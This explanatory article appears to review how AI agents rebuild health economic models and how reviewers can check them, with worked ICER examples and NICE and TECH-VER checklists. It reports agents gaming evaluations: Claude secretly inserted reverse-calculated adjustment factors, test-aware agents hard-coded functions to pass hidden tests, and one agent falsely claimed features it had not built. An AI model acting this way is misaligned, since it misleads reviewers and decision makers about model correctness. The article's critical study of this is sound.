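Health economists usually test AI by having it rebuild a published model and comparing the results. In *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with GPT-4, which at the time could handle only about 4,000 words at once. They split two partitioned survival models of cancer drugs into 33 and 37 prompts, rewrote the prompts until they could not improve them further, and ran the final versions 15 times each.

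For the lung cancer model, 14 of the 15 programs had no errors and the other had one minor error. For the kidney cancer model, nine of the 15 programs had no errors, and the other six had six minor errors and one intermediate error between them. The error-free programs produced incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs) within 1% of the published values.

This was impressive for GPT-4, but the test was lenient. Reason and colleagues tuned the prompts on the same two models they used for the test, supplied ready-made survival curves, and simplified a drug-dosing calculation that GPT-4 could not manage. They also graded errors by how long an economist took to fix them, and called anything under two minutes minor. By that rule, the earlier error of typing £500 instead of £5,000 would count as minor, even though it pushed the ICER well above NICE's range. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb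 funded the study and helped design and write it.

Newer language models need much less help. In November 2026, Hirst and Yakob reported in *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, given two published articles and the same prompt, both reproduced the total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) almost exactly. But the rebuilt cancer models were much less accurate on the difference in QALYs between treatments, which the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) depends on. The table gives each rebuilt model's QALY gain as a percentage of the published gain, for three ways of structuring the same model.

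| Structure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned survival | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Three health states | 105.8% | 82.5% |
| Five health states | 98.0% | 103.7% |

If the costs were right, a QALY gain of 82.5% of the true figure would raise the ICER by 21%. Such errors are hard to see in the totals because the gain is often a small difference between two much larger numbers. In the three-state model, patients on the drug get 2.464 QALYs and those on usual care get 2.342. If the drug's total were 1% too low, the gain would fall by a fifth and the ICER would rise to about £41,700. Matching total QALYs to within 1% is therefore weak evidence that a rebuilt model's ICER is right.

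In *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, Amdahl and Grindley found a similar pattern with their employer's commercial tool. Across seven models, total QALYs and life-years were off by 0.1% on average. Net monetary benefit, which converts QALYs into money at the threshold price and subtracts costs, was off by 2% on average and by 19% in the worst case. The sample was favourable because they chose three of the models partly for their good original reports and created the other four themselves.

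Patel and Cook, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development*, rebuilt four models from structured sheets of inputs and got incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs) within 10% of the published ones. They point out that independent human replications often differ by as much. But for the three-state model, 10% either way gives a range of £29,900 to £36,600, so the ICER could fall on either side of £35,000, the top of NICE's threshold range.

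In *Evaluation of Off the Shelf Agent Based AI Tool Claude Code* (2026), an ordinary coding agent did better with a model of dementia prevention. Its QALY gain was 0.044, compared with the published 0.043, and almost all its other results were within 3% of the published ones, though experts still had to guide the work and interpret the differences. *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models in Excel* (2026) also calls for an experienced economist and warns that relying too heavily on the tool can introduce significant errors.

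Some of the gaps come from misread inputs. In Hirst and Yakob's other model, which compared painkillers, GPT-5.5 misread how long patients take the drugs, so its cost estimates were 10% too low for one drug and 18% too low for the other. Claude's estimates were within about 0.1%.

### An Alzheimer's model that started 53% too high

The largest error in an ICER came from one of NICE's own projects. The company Value Analytics Labs used its AI tool, ValueGen.AI, to rebuild an American model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab and then adapt it to the UK. The rebuilt model gave an ICER of $360,000 per QALY, compared with the published figure of $236,000. NICE thought the likely cause was the basic cost of care for each age, which the model multiplies according to how ill the patient is. The two versions seem to have used different basic costs.

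The aim was to test adaptation, so the company considered the rebuilt model fit for purpose and went on to adapt it to the UK. An expert chose five kinds of input to replace, including costs and death rates, and the tool found British sources for them and updated the code. The UK version gave ICERs of £190,000 to £250,000. NICE could not say how accurate these were, because it had no published UK model to compare them with directly. The new cost inputs may have removed the original fault or left it in place, and the UK results don't show which.

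*Feasibility of Replicating a Published Health Economic Model From an ICER Report* describes another rebuild of a lecanemab model with the same tool. The rebuilt model gave an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio of $279,637 per QALY, 10% above the published $254,000. That published figure differs from the one in the other test, so the two tests may not have rebuilt the same analysis. The 10% gap also understates the model's errors, because two of them partly cancelled out. The extra cost was 4.6% too low, which lowers the ratio, and the QALY gain was 14% too low, which raises it.

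In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each to be carried out on the code left by the one before. The agents tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and on average 51% of chains ended with everything working. Telling the agents "verification failed" after each failure, and allowing one repair, raised that share to 59%. These were ordinary software projects, but an economist who has an agent build a model and adapt it later works the same way.

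### Fitting to the target

An agent asked to reproduce a published result can match it without building the right model. HEmodelR is a set of instructions, written by a health economist, for Claude to build decision models in R. To develop it, the economist had Claude rebuild published models and revise its code until life-years, QALYs and costs were close to the published values for every treatment. Claude sometimes achieved this by secretly inserting adjustment factors that it had calculated backwards from those values, and teaching it to stop took the economist a long time. The economist did not read all the code of the models later built with HEmodelR, and acknowledges that they may contain errors.

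For example, suppose an agent building the three-state model enters £500 instead of £5,000 for a year's care of a Sick person and finds that the model's costs don't match the published ones. It then multiplies the total cost of usual care by 10 and the total cost with the drug by 1.21. Both totals and the ICER of £33,300 now match the published figures. Then the company offers to cut the drug's price from £2,000 a year to £1,000. The correct model gives an ICER of £11,900, but the adjusted one gives £7,400 because the agent's factors fit only the original inputs.

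Coding agents do something similar when they can run the tests used to judge their work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers could reuse. The researchers used 222 tests to check how the table behaved on a demonstration page. Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them.

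In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read the tests' code. Eleven agents ran the tests and scored 221 or 222. Seven of these 11 had written some of the functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused library code, the score did not change. One agent delivered no library but reported that it had implemented the sorting, selection and resizing. In half of the 12 runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

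A model can also fit its data for the wrong reasons even when the agent isn't trying to get round a test. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked 16 language models to build models of physical devices from descriptions and measurements. One agent's model of a battery-powered motor matched the measurements almost as closely as sensor noise allowed, and it passed tests on five experiments that no agent had seen. Yet a simple comparison of energy in and energy out showed that the modelled motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had separately fitted two constants that physics requires to be equal, and the error cancelled out in everything the sensors measured.

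Agents do better work when they have a clear accuracy target, so it makes sense to give them one and keep some other tests back for the review. In Frochte and Schmidt's main experiment, the instructions gave the noise level but not how close the fit had to be. In 40 of 138 runs, the agent delivered a model that did not fit even the data used to fit it, and in 23 of those the agent mentioned the problem in its own report. The researchers then repeated some of the worst cases with the required accuracy in the instructions. Thirteen of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of the nine that received the original instructions.

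### How these errors compare with human ones

The six areas that Chilcott and colleagues used for faults in human-built models fit the agents' errors too.

| Area | Example from an agent |
|---|---|
| Description of the problem | Doubled a demand that was already doubled |
| Structure | Added a priority rule |
| Use of evidence | Misread how long patients take a painkiller |
| Implementation | Let an operator's breaks count as work |
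| Operation | Left the starting values in the file instead of the fitted ones |
| Presentation of results | Described a poor fit as close to the noise |

The last two examples come from Frochte and Schmidt. In one of two cases of the fifth kind, the agent's report listed almost perfect values, but the file still held the starting values, which gave results that differed from the measurements by 750 times the noise.

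The mix of errors in agent-built models looks different from that in human-built ones. Transcription errors made up 29% of the errors that Radeva and colleagues counted in human-built models, while none of the 30 silent errors in the manufacturing study was simply a mistyped number. Agents may be better at copying numbers, but they also had an easier task. The manufacturing tasks gave every number in a short text, whereas an economist collects inputs from trial reports, price lists and other papers, and has many more chances to pick up a wrong one.

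Agents also make the same mistakes as each other unusually often. In Panko's experiment, groups of three found more errors than individuals because different people noticed different things. By contrast, 15 of 18 attempts at the operator task went wrong in the same way. Using a language model from a different company may not help. In one of Frochte and Schmidt's tasks, eight runs with language models from four companies all got the mass of an object wrong by about 2.5%. The agents had joined the recorded values of the applied force with straight lines, which delayed every sudden change in the force. A second agent's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a model is correct than a second economist's would be.

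### Why a rebuild is easier than a new model

When an agent rebuilds a published model, the original team has already made most of the difficult choices, including which health states and sources to use and what to assume happens after the trial ends. A good report sets these out. *Using the r-hta-markov-replicator Skill; Case Study 1*, an earlier test by HEmodelR's author, depended on such a report. The instructions required detailed documentation of the model's structure, logic and parameters, which the American non-profit ICER publishes partly so that others can replicate its work.

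A new model rarely starts from such a complete description. The test with Estima was closer to the usual case, because the tool had the input values but only a short outline of the model. It had to fill the gaps itself, and its costs and QALYs differed from the original's by up to 37%. The agent's choices can also be hard to see in the results. In *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility* (2026), an analyst used AI to build the same model all at once and then piece by piece, and got nearly identical results. The weak points were decisions in the code that the specification had left open. The study recommends that reviewers check the code, for instance whether it makes probabilities add up to one, as well as the result.

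A rebuilt model can also be checked against a published result. Value Analytics Labs knew that its Alzheimer's model was off because it gave $360,000 and the published figure was $236,000. With a new model, there would have been no published figure to compare. The published model may even have been in the agent's training data. Frochte and Schmidt avoided public examples because of this risk.

NICE had not tested a completely new build by October 2025, and *Appendix B* to its report calls replication a "transitory but essential" way to benchmark AI tools. The manufacturing study is closer to a new build, because the agents had a description but no target to reproduce. Opus succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts on the four tasks that the researchers had held back, compared with 77 of 84 on the rest. It failed all six attempts at the held-back task with the misleading sentence about demand, and succeeded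 in 16 of 18 on the other three. Most real projects have longer descriptions than these tasks, with more sentences that someone could misread.

Matching a published model also doesn't prove that the rebuilt one is right. When the same researchers had agents rebuild a model of a welding workshop from a published study, the error turned out to be in the published model.

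## Checking the specification, the structure and the inputs

A reviewer can start without running the model, by checking what it should represent, how its parts fit together and where its numbers come from. The reviewer should look at the results last, because people tend to stop asking questions once they see a believable answer. *Choice and judgement in developing models for health technology assessment* (Chilcott, Tappenden and Paisley, 2010) quotes a modeller who said that once clinical experts are "not surprised" by a result, modellers tend to assume "you have got it right".

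### Running a face-validity review

A panel reviewing the face validity of a drug model needs at least a clinician who treats the disease and an economist who did not build the model. A panel reviewing a factory model needs someone who works on the line. *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing*, a Spanish study of loneliness, used experts in decision modelling and collaborators from the trial behind the model. Such collaborators know the subject well but have a stake in the result, so at least one panel member should have no stake in it.

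The panel first needs a description that a non-programmer can follow. Eddy and colleagues recommend one that covers the type of model, its intended uses, its funding, its structure, and its inputs and outputs. *Developing a fall prevention intervention economic model* describes a recorded walk-through of the health states and the transitions between them, which was circulated before the meetings. Panel members could then form their own views before hearing anyone else's.

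The panel then works through the model in order:

1. Structure and assumptions. For the three-state model in the first section, a clinician might ask whether patients really stop taking the drug when they fall ill.
2. Inputs. The model gives Sick people a 20% risk of dying each year, which may be right for patients in a trial and wrong for the older patients who will get the drug.
3. Results. Before seeing any, each expert writes down what they expect, such as the share of patients who will be Sick after three years. The panel then compares these figures with the model's 21%.

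The third step requires more than one set of results. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* recommends judging plausibility over a wide range of inputs, outputs and time horizons.

Reviewers should write their comments separately before they meet, because Panko's groups of inspectors did better than individuals by combining separate lists. The record should give each objection, who raised it, how the modeller replied, whether the objector accepted the reply, and how much the proposed alternative would change the result. Unresolved objections go to the decision maker. This would be more formal than usual practice. The 12 modellers Chilcott and colleagues interviewed often met clinicians, but none mentioned a formal method for running the meetings.

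NICE now has detailed advice on one common question: how long patients will live after the trial data end. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains how to obtain and report what experts know about long-term survival and how uncertain they are.

### The AdViSHE questionnaire

AdViSHE is a set of 13 questions that gives modellers a standard way to report which checks they did. To develop it, Vemer and colleagues collected 35 validation techniques from the literature and ran a Delphi survey, which has several rounds so that experts can revise their comments after seeing a summary of earlier ones. Between June 2013 and September 2014, 47 experts commented on how important and feasible the techniques were. The team dropped nine techniques, added nine that the experts proposed, and merged or reworded others. About 50 people then discussed a draft at a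 conference workshop.

| Part | Questions | What the modeller reports |
|---|---|---|
| A. Conceptual model | 2 | Whether experts judged the structure, and how it compares with other models or textbooks |
| B. Input data | 2 | Whether experts judged the inputs, and how well any fitted curves match the data |
| C. Program | 4 | Outside review, runs with extreme values, patients traced through the model, and tests of separate parts |
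| D. Results | 4 | Experts' opinion, and comparisons with other models, alternative inputs and real data |
| E. Anything else | 1 | Other techniques, such as having two people program the model separately |

A modeller who answers "no" must give a reason. Wherever experts judged the structure, inputs or results, the modeller states who they were, why they count as experts and how far they agreed. The form includes a question about independence only for the experts who examine the program, so a company could complete the other parts using a panel of its own advisers as the experts. A reviewer should therefore ask whether those experts were independent.

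AdViSHE produces no score, because a model can pass and still have a defect, and a score would make a subjective judgement look objective. Vemer and colleagues tried the form on two models, and it took a little over an hour each time. Because they had worked on both models, the trial tested whether modellers could fill in the form, not whether it helps anyone find errors.

A completed form is only a starting point for checking an agent-built model, because an agent can write 13 confident answers in seconds. But most questions also require the modeller to say where the evidence is, so the reviewer can open the test results instead of relying on the answer. Part C requires the modeller to list and justify any differences between the conceptual model and the finished program. This is probably the most useful item on the form for an agent-built model, but the agent's answer to it is the least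 reliable, because an agent that has misread the description does not know that the program differs from it.

### Do experts notice a wrong model?

No published experiment appears to have given experts a mix of sound and faulty decision models and counted how many they classified correctly. The closest evidence in health economics is about forecasts. *Why TSD26 Matters* (Beale, Freeman and Porteous) compared clinicians' survival estimates from nine NICE cancer appraisals with trial results published later. The estimates were off by more than 5% at 13 of 26 time points, and 12 of those 13 were too low. *Bridging the Gap* (Gahan, Law and colleagues) found that clinicians did better with blood cancers, where 66 of 89 estimates were within five percentage points. Both papers came from the same consultancy and could use only the few appraisals that had published the estimates.

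An expert whose estimates can be off by five percentage points would miss many faults, even though that is a small error for a forecast. In the three-state model, 89.3% of patients on usual care are alive after three years, compared with 91.7% of those on the drug. The expert could not reliably tell which figure belonged to which treatment. Likewise, a plant manager would have little reason to doubt the 94% utilisation that came from counting an operator's breaks as work.

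*Are "wrong" models useful?* (2022) reports 54 stories from 22 modellers about discrete-event simulations that they, their clients or both had identified as wrong. The stories show that people notice some wrong models, but they don't give a detection rate, because they can't include models that nobody recognised as wrong.

Experiments on related tasks are not reassuring. Goerger (2004), in *Validating computational human behavior models*, found that experts' biases significantly affected how they rated people's urban combat skills, although a better rating scale reduced the effect. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to add 15% to some answers and found that college students used it uncritically. A specialist looking at a familiar disease should do better than students doing routine sums, but a 15% error in the ICER would be enough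 to change many decisions.

Agents also write fluent reports on their models, which could make reviewers more confident than they should be. There seems to be no direct test of this either, and experiments on the explanations that language models give for their answers have had mixed results:

- In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
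- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether these were correct or not.
- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer further questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.
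- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two different kinds.

The first three results are reason enough to be careful. A panel can avoid most of the risk by judging the specification and a diagram of the structure before reading the agent's report.

### The choices nobody wrote down

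A panel can judge only what someone has written down, and most descriptions leave a lot out. Five of the 12 modellers Chilcott and colleagues interviewed treated designing a model and building it as separate activities, while three did both at once. One modeller pointed out that health modelling has no formal specification step like the one in software projects. Chilcott and colleagues argue that without a complete written description, nobody can say what the program should do, so verification can't be distinguished from validation.

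When a specification leaves something out, the agent fills the gap, often without saying so, and may choose something that only sounds right. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of a different kind of simulation, warns that language models may suggest plausible mechanisms with no empirical support.

More detail in the description reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote a specification of about 2,400 words for their model of a welding workshop. Although Pernas-Álvarez had helped create the original model, the two researchers still had to add operating rules that earlier drafts had missed. Agents using SimuLean built models with 87 to 402 elements from the final text. When given an earlier version, three of six agents merged all workstations of one kind into a single station with a count, so that they could vary the number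 easily. Those three models ran about 3% slower than the others. The difference disappeared with the final text, but nothing in the models themselves had revealed it.

The three-state model's specification also contains an ambiguous sentence: "The drug costs £2,000 a year for as long as the person stays Well." The model in the first section applies this cost to everyone who is still Well at the end of the year. But if the health service pays for a year's supply in advance, the model should apply it to everyone who is Well at the start. Both readings are legitimate, but the first gives an ICER of £33,300 and the second gives £36,500, which is above NICE's £35,000 limit.

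The following steps bring such choices into the open:

1. Define every output and give its unit. The drug cost, for instance, could be "pounds per patient over three years, charging £2,000 for each person who is Well at the start of a year, with no refund if they fall ill". The specification should also state when the model counts people. If it counted them halfway through each year, which is a common convention, the ICER would be £49,200.
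2. Have someone who did not write the specification read it before the agent starts. This reader calculates a few outputs by hand from the text alone. For the drug's cost in the first year, one reader would get £1,860 per patient and another £2,000, and the ambiguity would be obvious.
3. Ask the agent to list anything unclear before it builds. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest this as a cheap remedy, though they did not test it.
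4. Make the agent log every choice that the specification did not settle, and have a person accept or change each one.

The UK government's *Assumptions and decision log guide* recommends keeping all assumptions and decisions in one log, partly because they change during a project and partly because a single log makes the work easier to audit. For an agent-built model, the log should also show how much each choice matters:

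| Point left open | Agent's choice | Alternative | ICER with the alternative | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to charge for the drug | End of year | Start of year | £36,500 | Someone who knows how the health service buys it |
| How long the drug keeps working | Three years | One year | £67,400 | A clinician, with the trial data |

The agent will log only the choices it recognises as choices. A reviewer can find others by matching each rule in the program to a sentence in the specification, and should log any rule that has no match.

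These steps also make expert review practical when models are quick and easy to build. A panel can't meet every time an agent rewrites a program, but it can approve a specification and log once and meet again only if either changes. Other reviewers check each new program against the approved text.

### Tracing each input to its source

A model whose structure has been approved can still have wrong numbers. In *Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models*, Veljanoska and Szende had ChatGPT-4, now an old system, propose a model of Alzheimer's diagnosis. Its first structure matched a published model, but some of its costs were up to twice the published ones, and it underestimated how often people develop mild cognitive impairment.

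The usual remedy is a table with one row for each input, which a second person checks against the sources. Suppose the three-state model's risk of falling ill comes from a patient register in which 137 people fell ill over 1,300 person-years of follow-up. (One person followed for one year is a person-year.) The row might look like this:

| Input | Source | Published figure | Unit | Conversion | Value in model |
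|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of going from Well to Sick, usual care | Register report, table of new cases | 137 ÷ 1,300 = 0.1054 | Cases per person-year | 1 − e^(−0.1054 × 1) | 0.100 per year |

The conversion is necessary because the register gives a rate and the model needs a probability. A rate is the number of events per unit of follow-up time, while a probability is the share of people who have the event within a period. For a constant rate *r* over *t* years:

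probability = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Someone who entered the rate itself, and halved it for the drug, would get an ICER of £31,100 instead of £33,300. A larger error can occur if the source gives a five-year risk, say 41%. The correct yearly probability is 1 − 0.59^(1/5), or 0.10. Dividing 41% by five gives 0.082, which looks just as reasonable but raises the ICER to £42,700.

The formula treats falling ill as the only way to leave the Well state. Allowing for deaths in the same year would give a probability of about 0.099, so the modeller should also record in the row which method they used.

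The reviewer should trace the numbers in both directions. Tracing them from the sources to the model finds copying errors, which were among the most common faults in the NICE appraisals, and mistaken units, such as a mean in a field meant for a rate. Tracing them from the program back to the table finds numbers that have no source, and would reveal hidden adjustment factors like those in the earlier example. Tracing doesn't show whether the source was a good choice. A death rate from the wrong country passes if it was copied correctly, and only a panel member who knows the evidence is likely to object.

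### Fixing acceptance criteria in advance

Before reviewers see a model's results, they also need to decide what would count as good enough. Otherwise they can easily find reasons why a 7% discrepancy doesn't matter. A UK government list of quality questions for planning an analysis includes "How will you know you have answered the analysis question correctly?" AdViSHE includes a similar question about whether the modeller set acceptance norms beforehand, but only for tests of separate parts of the program.

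The margins should depend on the decision. The three-state model's ICER is so close to £35,000 that a margin of 10% would be useless. The margins should also apply to the differences in cost and QALYs, not to the totals, because even a 1% error in a total can move the ICER by thousands of pounds.

The agent should know the required accuracy and the definition of every output, but not all the test cases, since it may fit the model to any answers it can see. For the three-state model, the reviewer could calculate by hand the ICER at a drug price of £1,000 and keep the result secret. The model with the hidden adjustment factors would fail this test.

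Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira stored their four held-back tasks with a content hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits it. A reviewer can use the same method to prove that nobody adjusted the criteria after seeing the results. The reviewer must keep the file where the agent can't open it. The reviewer should also avoid telling the agent which hidden tests failed, since most of the agents Ma and colleagues tested fitted their work to the tests using only that information. Once a test has guided a repair, it is no longer a fair check, and the reviewer needs a new one.

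### A verified engine or new code

An agent can write a whole new program or set up a model in an engine that other people have already tested. The choice affects how much of the model a reviewer has to check.

SimuLean's developers, for example, test their engine after every code change by running 43 small models, whose results must match stored values, and hundreds of other tests. They also compared 15 results with exact answers from queueing theory. Twelve of the exact answers fell within the simulation's margin of error, and the other three were within 0.5%. With a tested engine, the reviewer doesn't have to check whether queues, breakdowns and shifts work properly, as they would each time with new code.

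On the first version of the workshop specification, an agent writing new code in SimPy took about 14 minutes and $2 per run, compared with about 100 minutes and $39 in SimuLean. These savings are small compared with the time and money needed for a careful review. The SimPy models had about 700 lines each, so at the recommended inspection speed of 100 lines an hour, one person would need seven one-hour sessions to read one. Nobody has measured how long it takes to review the SimuLean versions, which have hundreds of connections and dozens of special rules.

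A tested engine can still have faults. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found and fixed a few in SimuLean while the agents were using it. Users can also misunderstand an engine that works as designed, and one such misunderstanding led to the operator's breaks being counted as work. The advantage of using a tested engine also shrinks when it lacks a feature. With an earlier version that had no commands for bulk edits and diagnosis, agents wrote between 42 and 115 blocks of their own code per workshop model, so a reviewer would have had to check that code as well as the configuration.

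An engine makes most sense for an organisation that will review many models of the same kind, because it can test the engine carefully once and use it for all of them. In health economics, the nearest equivalent is a well-tested disease model that different teams reuse. For a single small model, new code is often the better choice. The three-state model has about 30 formulas, and two people could check them all in an afternoon.

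## Black-box tests and error checklists

Once the specification, structure and inputs look right, the reviewer can start running the model. In a black-box test, the reviewer changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should, without reading the code. White-box testing means reading the formulas or code. Most checklists put black-box tests first because they are much quicker.

### NICE's 14 tests

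NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) contains 14 black-box tests that its guideline developers used on a model of asthma treatment. NICE has since updated the list for internal use. The published version is a short example of how such tests work, and it applies to most cohort models.

| Subject | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 1. Set the discount rate to 0% | Discounted and undiscounted results are equal |
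| | 2. Raise the discount rate | Discounted costs and health results fall |
| Treatment effect | 3. Make all treatments equally effective | Health results are equal, apart from side effects |
| | 14. Make the new treatment more effective | Its total cost rises and the ICER falls |
| Costs and utilities | 4. Set all costs to 0 | All cost results are £0 |
| | 5. Set all utilities to 1 and remove losses from side effects | QALYs equal life-years |
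| | 6. Set all utilities to 0 | QALYs are 0 |
| Death and age | 7. Set mortality to 0 | Nobody dies |
| | 8. Raise mortality | More deaths at each time point |
| | 9. Raise the starting age | Life-years fall |
| | 10. Lower the starting age | Life-years rise |
| Time horizon | 11. Shorten it | Costs, QALYs and life-years fall |
| | 12. Lengthen it | Costs, QALYs and life-years rise |
| Side effects | 13. Remove them | Costs fall and QALYs rise |

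Many of these tests detect numbers typed into a formula instead of linked to the input. If the programmer of the three-state model had typed the drug's price of £2,000 into the cost formula, the drug arm would still cost £5,199 per patient when the reviewer set every cost input to zero for test 4. Test 1 detects a typed-in discount rate in the same way, and test 7 detects deaths that don't come from the mortality inputs.

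Other tests detect omissions in the model's calculations. With every utility set to 1, a year of life is worth one QALY, so total QALYs must equal total life-years. If the QALY formula left out the Sick state, test 5 would give 2.599 QALYs and 2.848 life-years for patients on the drug. The tests on the time horizon would reveal a model that applies the horizon to costs but not to QALYs.

Six of the tests (1 and 3 to 7) have an exact answer. The other eight predict only a direction, so a result that moves the right way by the wrong amount still passes.

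### A fault that the tests miss

In the silent logic error described earlier, the programmer applies the drug's risk ratio of 0.5 to the risk of falling ill and also, wrongly, to the risk of dying while Well. A risk ratio is the number by which a treatment multiplies a risk. The error lowers the risk of dying while Well from 0.02 to 0.01 a year for patients on the drug and doesn't affect usual care.

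| Per patient on the drug | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Years Well | 2.599 | 2.654 |
| Years Sick | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| QALYs | 2.464 | 2.514 |
| Cost | £6,443 | £6,562 |
| QALYs gained over usual care | 0.122 | 0.172 |
| Extra cost over usual care | £4,044 | £4,163 |
| ICER | £33,257 | £24,211 |

The fault moves the ICER from near the top of NICE's range to just below the bottom. None of the drug's totals changes by more than about 2%, so a reader would have no reason to question them.

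Nine of NICE's tests apply to this model. It has no discounting, starting ages or side effects, so the other five don't.

| Test | Correct model, drug arm | Faulty model, drug arm |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Risk ratio of 1 | 2.342 QALYs, same as usual care | 2.342 QALYs, same as usual care |
| 4. No costs | £0 | £0 |
| 5. Utilities of 1 | QALYs and life-years both 2.848 | QALYs and life-years both 2.905 |
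| 6. Utilities of 0 | 0 QALYs | 0 QALYs |
| 7. No mortality | No deaths | No deaths |
| 8. Death risks doubled | Deaths per 1,000 by year 3 rise from 83 to 160 | Deaths per 1,000 by year 3 rise from 56 to 106 |
| 11. Two years | QALYs fall to 1.684 | QALYs fall to 1.710 |
| 12. Four years | QALYs rise to 3.202 | QALYs rise to 3.283 |
| 14. Risk ratio of 0.4 | Cost falls to £6,311, ICER falls to £26,600 | Cost falls to £6,454, ICER falls to £19,500 |

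Both models pass the first eight tests, and both fail half of test 14, because the drug arm's cost falls when it should rise. A reviewer who saw only the passes and failures could not tell the models apart.

Tests 3 and 7 come closest to catching the fault, since they concern the drug's effect and the risk of death. But they use values at which the fault doesn't change the result, because multiplying a risk by 1 leaves it unchanged and half of zero is zero.

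NICE's tests would reveal the same mistake if the programmer had made it by typing 0.01 into the drug arm. In test 3, patients on a drug with no effect would live for 2.870 of the three years, compared with 2.816 on usual care. In test 7, some patients in the drug arm would still die. Both versions of the mistake give an ICER of £24,211, so whether the tests reveal it depends on how the programmer wrote it.

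### When a correct model fails

The failure in test 14 is a false alarm. With a risk ratio of 0.4 instead of 0.5, each patient spends an extra 0.055 years Well, which adds £110 to the cost of the drug, and 0.048 fewer years Sick, which saves £242 in care. The total therefore correctly falls by £132, from £6,443 to £6,311. In this model, the total would rise as NICE expects only if the drug cost more than about £4,400 a year. NICE's expectation suits the many new drugs that cost more than the care they replace, but a model can be correct without meeting it.

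A wrong model can even do better on this test than the correct one. In the earlier example of a transcription error, someone typed £500 instead of £5,000 for a year's care of a Sick person. With that error, strengthening the drug raises the cost of the drug arm from £5,323 to £5,409 and lowers the ICER, as test 14 requires. The wrong model therefore passes all nine tests, one more than the correct model.

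Mistakes in setting up a test also cause false alarms. When NICE had an AI tool run the 14 tests on the asthma model, the model failed the test that sets utilities to zero because a person had forgotten to reset the utilities that vary by age and sex. It passed once they corrected the set-up.

When a test fails, the reviewer should look for an explanation and record it with the result. As with acceptance criteria, the reviewer should work out the expected result for the particular model before running the test.

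### TECH-VER, stage by stage

TECH-VER, a longer checklist from 2019, covers the technical verification of health economic models in five stages. Its developers illustrated the stages with errors from company submissions, student projects and their own work.

| Stage | What the reviewer checks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Calculations that turn source data into inputs | A company converted yearly use of care into a weekly probability instead of dividing it by 52 |
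| 2. Events and states | The number of people in each state, and the costs and utilities they receive | A cancer model had negative numbers of people moving between some states |
| 3. Results | Totals, discounting and the ICER | Students listed the cost of giving chemotherapy under two headings and counted it twice |
| 4. Uncertainty | Reruns of the model with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges | A company assumed no uncertainty about a response rate because everyone in a small group had responded |
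| 5. Whole model | The user interface, speed, and comparisons with outside evidence | A button for restoring the main assumptions loaded different ones |

The error in the first row is easy to make. For someone who sees a doctor 26 times a year, the usual formula for a weekly probability gives 0.39, but the correct number of visits is 0.5 a week. The external review group noticed the discrepancy through its own rough calculation.

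In each of the first four stages, the reviewer works in the same order:

1. Find the relevant calculations and check that they are complete and match the report and the sources. Hidden sheets, password protection and typed-in numbers are warning signs.
2. Write a list of black-box tests for this particular model and run them.
3. Read the code for the most important calculations, which the reviewer chose in advance, and for any that behaved oddly in the tests.
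4. Recalculate the results in other software, or by hand, if reading the code doesn't explain the odd behaviour or the code is too hard to follow.

The checks run from quickest to slowest, which makes sense for a reviewer with a few weeks. However, the reviewer can miss a fault that passes the black-box tests and lies outside the calculations chosen for reading. The reviewer would probably find the planted fault, because TECH-VER includes the step that applies the drug's effect among the calculations it suggests reading.

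TECH-VER's list of black-box tests is also longer than NICE's, and several of its tests are stricter. One checks that the share of patients alive is no higher than in the general population. Suppose people of the same age in the general population have a 2% risk of dying each year, so 98% are alive after one year. In the correct model, 98% of patients on the drug are also alive, but in the faulty model 99% are, so the test finds the fault. It does so only because Well patients die at the same rate as everyone else. If the general population's risk were 0.5%, the faulty model would pass.

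Another test swaps the inputs of two treatments and checks that their results also swap. If the programmer wrote a separate formula for each arm and only the drug's is faulty, giving the drug's risk ratio to usual care yields 2.464 QALYs instead of 2.514, which reveals the fault. The test misses the fault if both arms use the same faulty formula, because the results still swap.

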